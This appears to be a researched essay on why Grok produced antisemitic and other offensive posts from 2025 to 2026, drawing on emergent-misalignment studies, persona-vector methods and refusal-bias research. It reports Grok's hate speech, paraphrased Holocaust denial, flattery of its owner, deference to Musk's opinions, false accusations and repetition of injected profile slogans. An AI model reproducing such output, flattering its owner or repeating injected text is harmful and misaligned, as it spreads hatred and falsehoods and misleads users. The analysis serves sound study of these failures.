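A language model learns to continue text, and in its training text, tone and opinion are correlated. People who announce online that they aren't afraid to offend the politically correct tend to write about certain subjects and take certain sides. Putting that phrase in an instruction therefore leads the model to write as that kind of person would, including the opinions. xAI relied on this effect in the conspiracy-theorist prompt that 404 Media reported, which defines the character partly by its favourite forums and videos.

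*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) tested the effect with 90 personas. The researchers used the system prompt to make ChatGPT talk like each one and collected its remarks on 123 subjects, including genders and races. Under some personas, its output was up to six times as toxic as its default. Toxicity also varied greatly with ChatGPT's opinion of the persona, and it was higher toward some groups than others. A short instruction about how to talk had changed whom the model insulted. But ChatGPT has changed a lot since 2023, and the instruction gave the model a particular character to imitate, which xAI's three lines did not.

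Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues (2024), in *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, came closer to isolating the step from rudeness to antisemitism. They started each run with a bland statement about one of 1,266 religious, national or ethnic groups and repeatedly asked a model to make the text harsher, leaving it to choose any further targets. With PaLM 2, a Google model, 70,477 of 75,960 runs produced at least one toxic rewrite, and a run lasted about five rewrites on average. The researchers had set the model's safety filter to the weakest level, so most of its external protection was off.

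The researchers then tried other models, collecting 1.3 million responses from ten in all. Antisemitism, including calls for extermination, was a recurring theme. Of 10,484 passages that mentioned the Holocaust, 94.9% misrepresented it by denying it or blaming Jews for it. Another language model classified the passages, and a hand check of 200 agreed with its results. The researchers had asked for toxicity, but much of the specific content came from the models' training. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted the procedure, which suggests that developers can train models not to respond this way. The study shows what a request for toxicity can produce, but xAI never explicitly made that request of Grok, and the study doesn't show that a request for frankness would have the same effect.

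A CNN reporter got a similar result from Grok itself. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment* describes how CNN told Grok 4 to take on that tone, and the chatbot answered that people should be careful around Jews, whom it accused of controlling banks and television. CNN repeated the test several times over several days, and by that Sunday Grok no longer answered that way. The test shows that the successor model could still easily be prompted to make antisemitic claims days after the scandal. But a request for a white nationalist tone is also a request for white nationalist opinions, so the experiment can't show what a request for mere edginess would do.

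In the New York Times test of Grok's July prompts, which FlowingData quotes, many answers on social issues moved left, which shows that the traits are less tightly linked than this explanation implies. If the "politically incorrect" line had made Grok adopt a complete right-wing character, its views on abortion and discrimination should have moved right along with its views on the economy.

### What training experiments add

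In a crude early case from 2022, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on more than three years of posts from 4chan's far-right "Politically Incorrect" board and let the result, GPT-4chan, post there. It wrote like the board's regulars, with the same slurs and conspiracy theories. This needs no special explanation, because he had trained it on hateful posts.

Three years later, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The examples contained no hateful opinions, but the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The experts they surveyed beforehand had not expected this. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post by another research team, models trained this way encouraged users to harm themselves, declared that AI should enslave humans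 and produced rampant sexism. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow kind of bad example.

Other teams have reproduced the effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. One model trained only on bad advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

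Wang and colleagues then looked for a cause in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. They used a second program to break these down into 2.1 million features, each of which responds to some recognisable kind of text, and checked which had become more active after the bad training. The most important one responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Artificially turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o give harmful answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models made their answers less harmful.

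Six of the ten features with the strongest influence on misalignment involved sarcasm or snide understatement. In ordinary chat logs, three of those six responded most strongly to instructions to act as a sarcastic assistant, the kind of instruction xAI had been offering since Fun Mode. OpenAI also trained a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, by rewarding it for bad advice. In that reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as taking on a different character, including an "edgy persona".

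This is the best evidence that an edgy manner and harmful content are closely linked inside a model, but it doesn't show that asking for sarcasm makes a model dangerous. The researchers turned each feature up as far as they could while keeping the model's answers coherent, and there is no sign that an ordinary instruction has as strong an effect. ChatGPT users often ask for sarcastic replies without getting advice to rob banks. The researchers also didn't test Grok.

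The toxic persona apparently comes from the model's training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Bad training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and personas used to get around safety rules, and weakened features tied to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Turning up single features pushed well-behaved models to misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text that activates these features most, and kept finding stories about villains and domination. So the character that emerges draws heavily on fiction. "MechaHitler" fits that description, although users influenced Grok's choice of the name.

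Unlike those experiments, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a post by an independent researcher, tested a model trained on bad manners alone. Its author had a model add swearing to about 2,000 harmless factual answers without changing their content, then fine-tuned a small version of Llama on the result. An automated judge scored the new model's replies to Betley and colleagues' questions. The author reread the 75 replies with the worst scores and found only 10 clearly malicious, compared with none from a comparison model. The rest mostly sounded like a person who swears a lot. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model often proposed far-left policies, such as extreme redistribution of wealth.

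Swearing pushed this model's politics left, so rudeness alone doesn't explain Grok's praise of Hitler. Something more specific must have moved Grok in that direction. One candidate is the phrase "politically correct", because it is mostly a complaint that one side of politics makes about the other. Others are the hostile posts in the bot's threads and searches, and Grok's training data. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher, told Engadget that the posts available for training could have grown more hateful as X relaxed its moderation, but that nobody can say for sure without seeing the data.

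Read suggests in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that Grok was imitating Musk, and that this added to the effects of a badly written prompt and changes in the training data. Imitation fits the first-person reply about Jeffrey Epstein and Grok 4's habit of searching for Musk's opinions. It fits the Hitler posts less well, since Grok's praise went far beyond anything Musk was saying in public.

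Some results suggest that fine-tuning can misalign a model partly by making it strange, even if the training text is harmless. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reported misalignment after training on crude but harmless text about excrement. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that attributes human-like motives to models, found misalignment when it repeated that experiment on a small Llama model, and again when it trained on unpopular tastes in art and music. On this view, the further a model moves in any direction from the assistant it was trained to be, the less of its good behaviour it keeps. A comic or offensive persona also moves the model away from that assistant.

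The exact percentages deserve some caution. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), they depend on which model acts as judge and where researchers set the threshold, and plain loss of ability after fine-tuning can look like malice. The judge in the profanity post, for example, marked down harmless replies for swearing even when told to ignore the tone. The effect is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal state before fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answer to each question would be afterward, so the bad training evidently acts on dispositions the model already has.

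Musk planned to train Grok on "politically incorrect" claims from X users, some of them false. Training on that collection unfiltered would have closely resembled an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who mixed wrong health advice into a set of correct answers. A 25% share of wrong advice was enough to produce mild misalignment. At 5%, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although tests of the model's answers did not yet detect a problem. This kind of damage takes little data to undo once someone notices it, since about 120 examples of secure code almost entirely reversed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

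*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that training examples don't have to be wrong to cause misaligned answers. Several Llama and Qwen models were fine-tuned on answers that were appropriate in one setting, then tested in another where the same behaviour was not. On questions of gender equality, misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. A company that trained a model on insults suited to a private comedy act could expect some of them to turn up elsewhere. This is less of a worry for Grok because xAI appears to have built most of its personas with prompts, though the company hasn't published its training data.

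### Measuring a trait inside the model

A method from Anthropic can measure a trait whether it comes from a prompt or from training. Chen and colleagues called the measurements persona vectors, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how they work. The researcher starts with a written description of a trait, such as malice. An automated process uses it to get the model to produce some answers that show the trait and others that don't, and records the activations for each. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

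v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector, αv, to the model's activations as it writes. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. The researcher can also measure how far the activations lean in the direction of v without changing them.

The second use is the relevant one for Grok. An engineer could add "reply like a human, keep it engaging" to the prompt and see whether the model's internal state shifted toward hostility, even when its answers stayed polite. Nobody outside xAI has published such a measurement for the July 2025 prompts, and making one would require access to the model's internals, which the API doesn't provide.

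### Weakened refusal

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, asked what exactly a system prompt changes when it makes a model refuse less. A model might become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might tell them apart as well as ever and simply be more willing to answer. They separated the two possibilities with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study judgement. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

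d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A high d′ means that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request well. A high c means that it is reluctant to refuse anything.

The researchers gave 13 models the same requests under eight families of system prompt, such as one that favoured direct answers and one that favoured refusing, and collected about 2.4 million responses. The prompts mostly changed c, which averaged 0.302 under prompts that favoured refusal and 0.553 under prompts that favoured answering. The difference was in the same direction in all 13 models. Changes in d′ were small and inconsistent. For a typical model in the study, with a d′ of about 2.4, the formulas imply that the share of unsafe requests refused would fall from roughly 82% to 74%.

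This suggests that Grok's old instructions could have made it less willing to refuse requests without making it any worse at recognising hate. But a fall of eight percentage points is modest next to what Will Stancil described, a bot that had refused requests for violent posts about him and then wrote hundreds. The study's prompts set safety priorities in calm language and none told a model to be offensive, so the study may understate the effect of a provocative persona. The newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

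The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured this with partial eta squared, which shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation one factor explains once the others are set aside. For c, it was 0.942 for the model and 0.286 for the prompt family. For d′, it was 0.914 for the model and 0.080 for the prompt family. This gives some support to Ian Bicking's view that a small prompt change couldn't have had the same effect on every company's chatbot.

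Tests that do assign personas also find effects on refusal. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in models from Chinese developers, the persona, the wording of the request and the social group under discussion together affected how often a model refused and how toxic its answers were. The OpenAI work suggests why. The toxic persona feature responds strongly to jailbreaks (messages written to get a model past its safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Role-play jailbreaks therefore seem to activate much the same feature as training on bad advice does. A persona can change what a model agrees to as well as what it volunteers, so weakened refusal may be hard to separate from traits that spread from one context to another.

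### The three explanations applied to xAI's lines

Willison reproduces the three lines, and each best fits a different explanation. The line about not being afraid to offend is the only one with a political cue, so it is the most likely to make the model also adopt a set of opinions. The instruction to reflect a post's tone conflicts most directly with the bot's duty to answer responsibly. The instruction to reply "just like a human" is the vaguest, but it steers the model away from the assistant role, in which it learned most of its refusals.

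Suppose the bot, carrying all three lines, gets two requests. One is a leading question in a hostile thread like Andrew Torba's. The other is a neutral question, such as who the person in a screenshot is. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Explanation | Hostile thread | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions compete | The bot joins in with the thread's hostility, whichever side it comes from | An ordinary, chatty answer, unless a search brings in hostile posts |
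| Traits travel together | The bot is hostile in one political direction and may go further than the thread does | Bigoted remarks can appear that nobody asked for |
| The persona weakens refusal | The bot writes whatever abuse the users request | An ordinary answer, because there is nothing to refuse |

Grok's answers to leading questions fit all three rows, so its praise for Hitler, the most notorious part of the episode, does little to help choose between them. The thread was far-right, the question invited a far-right answer, and a model with better safeguards would have declined.

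The abuse that users deliberately sought is more informative. The Polish posts attacked targets on opposing sides, which is more consistent with a bot that matched each user's mood or had stopped refusing than with one that held stable far-right opinions. The posts about Stancil support the same interpretation.

Weakened refusal can't explain the sneer at the surname Steinberg, because nobody had asked for it. Travelling traits can, since a character who enjoys offending people would volunteer such a remark. Competing instructions can too, but only if the bot also applied the instruction about tone to posts it had found by searching.

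Other replies from the same days fit the explanation of competing instructions better than that of a far-right persona. If Grok had adopted such a persona everywhere, it should have made offensive remarks in answer to all sorts of harmless questions, and it probably would not have kept blaming Trump for cuts to the weather service. The surviving screenshots of offensive remarks mostly involve hostile material, but they are too selective a sample to be decisive.

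The bot's later posts in the Steinberg thread look more like the effect of a persona. It kept returning to the surname after users had corrected it, and a model tends to stay in a character it has begun to play. Dutta and colleagues saw something comparable when they fed hostile output back to the models that had written it and asked for more. Hostile posts and the order about tone plausibly prompted the bot's first remark, which then helped to keep it posting in the same way. If so, the explanations are compatible.

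### Attempts to reproduce the episode

Nobody appears to have published a full reproduction of the incident that combines the July instructions, hostile threads and several companies' models. The New York Times experiment, which The Decoder describes, comes closest, but it included neither hostile threads nor the old instructions that xAI later blamed. CNN tested xAI's chatbot, but asked for a tone far more explicit than anything in xAI's prompts.

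Laboratory studies tend to leave out the kind of prompt xAI used. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) is typical. It gives models 1,200 passages to continue under a neutral system prompt, one that openly demands violent and hateful content, and one that forbids it. xAI's instructions fall somewhere between the neutral prompt and the hateful one, in the range where a developer wants cheek but not bigotry. Most edgy products would operate in that range, but it has been studied much less than either end. The evidence that a mild request for attitude can bring out hatred therefore consists mainly of Grok's behavior on 8 July and experiments that pushed models much harder.

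## How has Grok behaved since the July 2025 changes?

xAI launched Grok 4 the night after the Hitler posts, and within a week it had edited the new model's instructions to deal with two fresh embarrassments. Those repairs were narrow. The bot on X kept picking up falsehoods and abuse from its users, and for a few days in November 2025 it praised Elon Musk so lavishly that he disowned the praise.

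### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

By 11 July, users had noticed that Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts before answering contested questions. In one test, a user asked it to say in one word whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Its reasoning log, which users could read, showed that it searched X for posts from Musk's account mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. It then cited his position as a source. The Decoder reports similar searches for questions about abortion and the First Amendment, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

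The prompt did not tell Grok to consult Musk's views. It told the model to find sources representing every side of contested topics. Willison thought the most likely explanation was that Grok had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and so used his views as a guide for its answers. Grok's responses to different wording support this explanation. When users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a longer answer with a range of sources and a table of arguments for and against.

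xAI gave much the same account on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that as xAI's Grok 4 it should find out what the company or Musk had said and fall in line.

Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) called Grok's searches for Musk's views the "real smoking gun" and more revealing than the antisemitic posts. I think that goes too far, since nobody found an instruction to consult Musk and the published prompt suggested otherwise. But a user who asked Grok for its opinion on Gaza got Musk's, whether or not anyone at xAI had intended it. Outsiders found the fault in two days with a handful of political questions, so xAI could have caught it before launch by asking the same questions and reading the logs.

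xAI tried to fix this by adding a line to the system prompt that told Grok to answer from its own "independent analysis" and not from Musk's stated beliefs. The line rules out one source of opinions, but it doesn't change whatever in the weights made the model identify with Musk.

### The surname loop

Grok 4's tendency to search caused the other fault that xAI patched that day. If a user asked "What is your surname?", Grok had no answer, so it searched the internet, which in mid-July 2025 was full of jokes and news stories about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The search returned the meme, and Grok gave it as its name.

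Grok gave this answer without being provoked. A chatbot posts something outrageous, people copy and mock it, search engines index the copies, and the chatbot later retrieves them as evidence about itself. Each repetition gives people another screenshot to share. Replacing the model doesn't break the loop, because the evidence is on the web and not in the model's weights. Grok 3 wrote the original posts, and Grok 4 picked up the name from web pages about them.

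xAI's patch addressed this directly. For questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, it told the model that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and that it should avoid searching. The company later added the words "even when asked", presumably because users could get round the rule by telling Grok to go and look.

The rule about searching was a sensible fix, but it applies only when Grok is answering. Later models train on text from the web, which now contains a great deal about MechaHitler, and the rule can't stop them from learning from it. It is unknown whether that text has affected any later version of Grok.

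The rule also told Grok to trust its own knowledge about itself but didn't tell it to admit when it had none, which left it to guess. In August 2025, X briefly suspended the bot's account. Grok told users this was because it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok didn't know why it had happened.

The rule also covered no subject other than Grok. In September 2025, after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, the bot named an innocent Canadian as the killer, repeating a claim from a fake X account that posed as a television station. The man deleted his social media account because of the harassment. In April 2026, Grok told readers in Japan that two candidates for governor of Kyoto were tied in a newspaper poll, when the newspaper had reported that the incumbent was ahead. An election watcher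 traced the error to a right-wing account that supported the challenger. The bot had similarly misidentified "Cindy Steinberg" by relying on what it found on X.

### Flattering Musk, November 2025

On 17 November 2025 xAI announced Grok 4.1, which it said had a better personality and more emotional intelligence. The company had already run the model quietly on live traffic for two weeks, showing people pairs of answers without naming the models that wrote them and using their choices to refine the new model's behaviour. In an early test, Gizmodo found the new version more "eager to please".

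Three days later, users were sharing Grok's claims about Musk. It said he was ahead of LeBron James in "holistic fitness", could beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match, and rivalled Leonardo da Vinci and Isaac Newton in intelligence. When people objected, Grok defended these claims, saying that Musk had trained in judo, karate, Brazilian jiu-jitsu and "no-rules street fighting" in his youth, according to MobileSyrup (2025). The Daily Beast quotes a deleted post in which Grok said it would vaporise Slovakia to save Musk's brain.

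Musk wrote on 20 November that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into "saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a request to push a model past its intended limits. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* notes that he didn't explain how seemingly straightforward questions could be adversarial. The Daily Beast adds that many of the prompts were open-ended and that Grok appeared to praise him without being asked to.

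He had a point about some of the posts. By the time users were asking who would win a urine-drinking contest, they were plainly trying to get a funny answer. But they had started because Grok already tended to give such answers, and his explanation doesn't account for that tendency.

Musk had complained in July that Grok was too eager to please its users, but that fault doesn't explain why it praised its owner. A bot that agreed with whoever was asking should have told an admirer of LeBron James that James was fitter than Musk. Choosing a model by users' preferences, as xAI did in its two-week trial, doesn't explain the praise either, because it would also push the model toward pleasing the person in the conversation. Asking the same questions with other billionaires' names in place of Musk's would test whether Grok flatters them too.

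The July patch did little to prevent these claims. It told Grok not to take its opinions from Musk's stated beliefs, but Musk had never claimed that he could beat Tyson or outrun James, so Grok could make the claims without drawing on his views. The association with Musk that xAI had noticed in July may have reappeared in a different form, but this is a guess, and xAI's new personality training could equally have caused the claims.

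### The Auschwitz post, the same week

On the day xAI announced Grok 4.1, the bot posted Holocaust denial in French. The Jewish Chronicle (2025) reports that a user had asked it to comment under a post about a French neo-Nazi. Grok replied that the plans of the crematoria at Auschwitz showed rooms designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus, with ventilation suited to that purpose and not to mass executions. Zyklon B was the cyanide pesticide that the Nazis used to murder people in the gas chambers. *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* (Adamson, 2025) reports that Grok's French posts also listed Jewish public figures, which recalls the lists of surnames it had given in July.

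The Auschwitz reply was still on X two days later and had a million views, according to JusticeInfo's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. French prosecutors added it to an existing investigation of X. Grok then posted that it had been wrong, that the reply was gone, and that the Nazis had murdered more than a million people at the camp. X offered no explanation, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday.

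The AP also asked Grok about Auschwitz that Friday, and its answers appeared accurate. This is mildly reassuring, but a reporter's direct question is an easier test than a request to join in under a post about a neo-Nazi. A model can answer questions about the history accurately and still write something else when the surrounding text prompts it.

Grok sneered and joked in July, but it wrote the French post in a dry, technical tone, so an instruction to be edgy is an unlikely cause. Holocaust deniers often write this way, and Grok could have picked up the tone from its training text, a search or the thread. The nearest precedent is Grok's reply of May 2025, which coolly doubted the figure of six million dead. That reply came before the "politically incorrect" line existed, and the Auschwitz post came four months after xAI had removed the retired instructions it blamed for the July posts.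 Grok can therefore repeat this kind of claim without either set of instructions.

### Undressing photographs and mocking the dead

xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine, came out in late July 2025 with a "Spicy" mode that allowed nudity. In December, people realised that they could tag the bot on X under a photograph of somebody else and have it show that person in a bikini or underwear. Most of the targets were women, and some were children.

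Musk encouraged the trend at first. Masnick and Bode of Techdirt report that he asked Grok to put his head on a picture of Ben Affleck in a bikini and replied "perfect" to the result. As reports about children spread, he said that anyone using Grok that way would "suffer consequences".

Spicy mode was opt-in, but Grok's image edits appeared publicly under strangers' pictures. xAI said it would limit the editing function to paying members, according to the German broadcaster DW, but that limit did little for the people in the photographs. According to a later DW report, X also restricted some image features, including the "undressing" edits that people had complained about.

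The episode most like July 2025 came over a weekend in March 2026, when X users asked Grok for "vulgar" comments about football clubs. In *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*, Carroll (2026) reports for Sky News that Grok falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 fans died, and insulted the city. Sky News also found obscene and racist posts about Islam and Hinduism.

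According to a Sky News report on Roch Valley Radio, an account with Celtic branding told Grok not to hold back about Celtic's Glasgow rivals, Rangers, and Grok blamed Rangers for the 1971 Ibrox stadium disaster. Manchester United reportedly complained about Grok's vulgar remarks on the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people.

Users asked Grok for vulgar posts about Liverpool, and it included the false accusation about Hillsborough. Rival fans in Britain have long taunted each other about stadium disasters, and prosecutors have brought cases over it. The lie about Hillsborough is a standard insult in these taunts, so a model asked to be vulgar about Liverpool can imitate them. This is good evidence that asking a model for a certain tone also affects what it claims. In one respect it is better evidence than the Hitler posts, because the users' requests are on record and xAI has not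 blamed any stray instructions.

LBC, a British radio station, quotes replies in which Grok defended its Hillsborough post to critics. Grok wrote that the post was not hate speech under UK law because football fans aren't a protected group, and that it was only an exaggerated response to a request for banter. Whether or not the legal argument is correct, the post's claim about the fans was false, and bereaved families on X had not requested the post.

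Sky News found that some requests for "vulgar" comments no longer got a reply, which may mean xAI had blocked certain words. If so, the fix was weak, since users can ask for "savage" or "brutal" comments instead. X deleted the posts that Sky News flagged but announced no change to how Grok handles such requests.

### How Grok compares with other chatbots

The largest comparison of how AI models handle antisemitism comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against it. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama. The tests included survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, documents to summarise and images to interpret, and both people and AI systems judged the answers. Claude came first with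 80 out of 100, and The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* reports that Grok came last.

The ADL tested Grok between August and October 2025, after xAI's July repairs and before Grok 4.1. Grok ranked last, although the repairs should have been working by then. The ranking can't show whether Grok had improved since the scandal, because the ADL had no earlier score for comparison.

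The score also measures something narrower than the headlines suggested. The ADL mainly tested whether a chatbot recognised a hateful idea and argued against it, so a model could lose points for summarising a bigoted document without comment. That is a fault, but a milder one than praising Hitler unprompted. The overall score combines results on hostility to Jews, hostility to Zionism and other extremism, and Gizmodo notes that antisemitic and anti-Zionist rhetoric differ. Readers who disagree with the ADL about when criticism of Israel becomes bigotry will want to see the separate scores.

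The ADL designed its prompts to resemble those of an average user rather than a troll. Grok gets prompts from many trolls on X, so the index probably understates how badly it would behave there. One finding is relevant to personas. When asked to write a script for a YouTube character, some models produced lines about Jewish-controlled central banks as "puppet masters". The ADL's summary doesn't name those models.

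Other tests have found problems that Grok shares with other chatbots. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, found in October 2025 that Grok often amplified pro-Kremlin narratives by citing X posts from journalists at the Russian state broadcaster RT. ChatGPT also relied heavily on Russian state-linked sources when answering questions about NATO and Ukrainian recruitment.

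Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI that put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Their combined answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. With a failure rate that high, much of what people complain about in Grok's political answers must be common to the industry. The study wasn't about insults or antisemitism, where Grok's record is distinctive.

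xAI's own evidence has improved. When Grok 4 came out, the company had not published system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and test results. It did publish a model card with Grok 4.1. In the card and the announcement, it reported fewer factual errors than in earlier versions and gave scores for emotional intelligence and creative writing. It also cited high places on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers.

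Most of these figures come from xAI's internal tests or public leaderboards, and they reasonably suggest that people liked Grok 4.1 more than its predecessors. But voters on LMArena see private answers to their own questions, not the replies Grok writes under strangers' posts on X. Within days of the announcement, the public had seen the Auschwitz reply and the tributes to Musk.

### Grok on Musk, and on religion, in 2026

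By August 2026, users had found a way to make Grok post attacks on Musk. They put slogans in their X profiles that accused him of watching child abuse videos or called for his assassination, then asked Grok to repeat the profile text. Grok repeated the slogans publicly under its own name. X deleted the posts and banned some of the accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, but neither xAI nor Musk made a formal statement.

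Grok's explanation was a "prompt-injection glitch". Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so that it follows them instead of its developer's. The label doesn't fit well, because the profiles contained slogans, not instructions, and the user openly asked Grok to repeat them. The simpler fault was that Grok would repeat a stranger's words without evaluating their content. xAI had blamed a similar weakness for the Hitler posts in July 2025, but this time no edgy instruction was needed, and the victim was the company's owner.

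Grok has also taken sides on religion. On 1 October 2026 a user asked it to remove the false gods from a picture of Jesus among other deities, and it left only Jesus. Christianity Daily's *Grok AI Affirms Jesus as “Son of God”* reports that Grok then affirmed, when asked directly, that God had raised Jesus from the dead, citing the biblical record and historical evidence. Asked whether Muhammad's Night Journey happened, Grok said no, on the grounds that the story rests solely on Islamic texts.

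Grok applied two standards there. The Roman and Jewish historians it cited are evidence that Jesus existed and that the Romans executed him, but for the resurrection it relied on Christian texts. It added that it had no personal faith. The first request had pushed it toward a verdict, since removing the false gods from a picture requires deciding which ones are false, but Grok could have asked the user what he meant.

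The most recent case also involves Musk, who on 8 November 2026 replied to a meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade, posted by an account called VladTheInflator, and asked Grok whether it was true. Grok rated the meme "mostly accurate". Another user then asked Grok to confirm that Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok answered "Yes" and quoted posts in which the account had said that being called a Nazi "feels like a compliment". It added that Musk had replied to the account and reposted it several times before.

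*Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) presents this as the chatbot turning on its creator. A year earlier, Grok had rated Musk's intelligence alongside Newton's. The change suggests that xAI was not shielding him from this kind of fact, as someone at the company had tried to do in February 2025. But Grok had also just endorsed a racist meme when Musk asked, so each questioner got roughly the answer that the question invited. Finding out whether Grok's answers depended on the evidence or on the user's views would require asking both questions again from accounts with the opposite views.

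## What did governments and customers do about the posts?

Turkey and Poland took official action on 9 July 2025, the day after Grok praised Hitler. Five days later, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. By early December 2026, no regulator was known to have fined xAI over the July posts, and the US military had Grok on its classified networks.

### Turkey's court orders

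On 9 July, prosecutors in Ankara opened a criminal investigation into Grok's insults against President Erdoğan, Atatürk and Islam. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the laws the prosecutors cited punish such insults with up to four years in prison. An Ankara court also ordered a block on about 50 of the bot's posts. Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert at Istanbul Bilgi University, said this made Turkey the first country to censor Grok.

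The court blocked the posts on grounds of national security and public order rather than under the insult laws, according to bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law allows blocking on those grounds without a conviction. Press freedom groups have criticised Article 8/A for letting authorities block content without enough scrutiny by judges, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*.

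The criminal investigation is complicated because an insult needs an author, and it is hard to say who wrote a reply that a model composed at a user's request. Gönenç Gürkaynak, a lawyer who represents X in Turkey, said he could never have predicted that Grok would face criminal prosecution, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X’s AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe*. Later coverage mentions no charges against a user, X or xAI.

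Early reports also disagreed about how much the court had banned. bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses* described a nationwide ban on the chatbot and quoted prosecutors who said the court had approved one. But the transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said Turkey had not yet imposed a total ban but would if necessary. bianet's later article resolves the disagreement by describing two orders in July, a broad one against Grok that nobody enforced and a narrower one against the 50 posts. X deleted some of the 50 and hid the others from users in Turkey, so people elsewhere could still read the hidden ones.

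The broad order may have failed partly for technical reasons, since bianet wondered whether anyone could block Grok without affecting X. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) found the chatbot still available in Turkey on 14 July. Asked about the ruling, Grok called it "a bummer" and guessed that its makers would comply just enough to keep it running.

In September a court ordered a block on the whole @grok account, again citing national security. Nazli (2025), in *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*, reported on 11 September that X had not yet applied the block and that nobody knew which court had ordered it. If X had complied, users in Turkey would have lost the public bot but kept the chatbot built into X. Turkey later blocked at least 12 more Grok posts.

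Fifty posts is a small number by Turkish standards. Nazli reports that the authorities blocked about 310,000 web addresses in 2024, only 938 of them through court rulings. Turkey also blocks news sites, dating apps and sellers of mobile data plans, so the order is weak evidence of how serious the posts were.

### Poland's complaint to Brussels

Poland's government had no comparable way to block the posts, so it turned to the European Union. On 9 July the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology. He asked her to open an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, and to prevent further abuses of citizens' fundamental rights.

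Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025) presented the complaint as a response to Grok's insults against Polish politicians, including the prime minister. The letter had a stronger basis, according to Stieffatre's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. Gawkowski argued in the letter that the harm happened "not... by accident, but by design", and cited the "politically incorrect" line as evidence.

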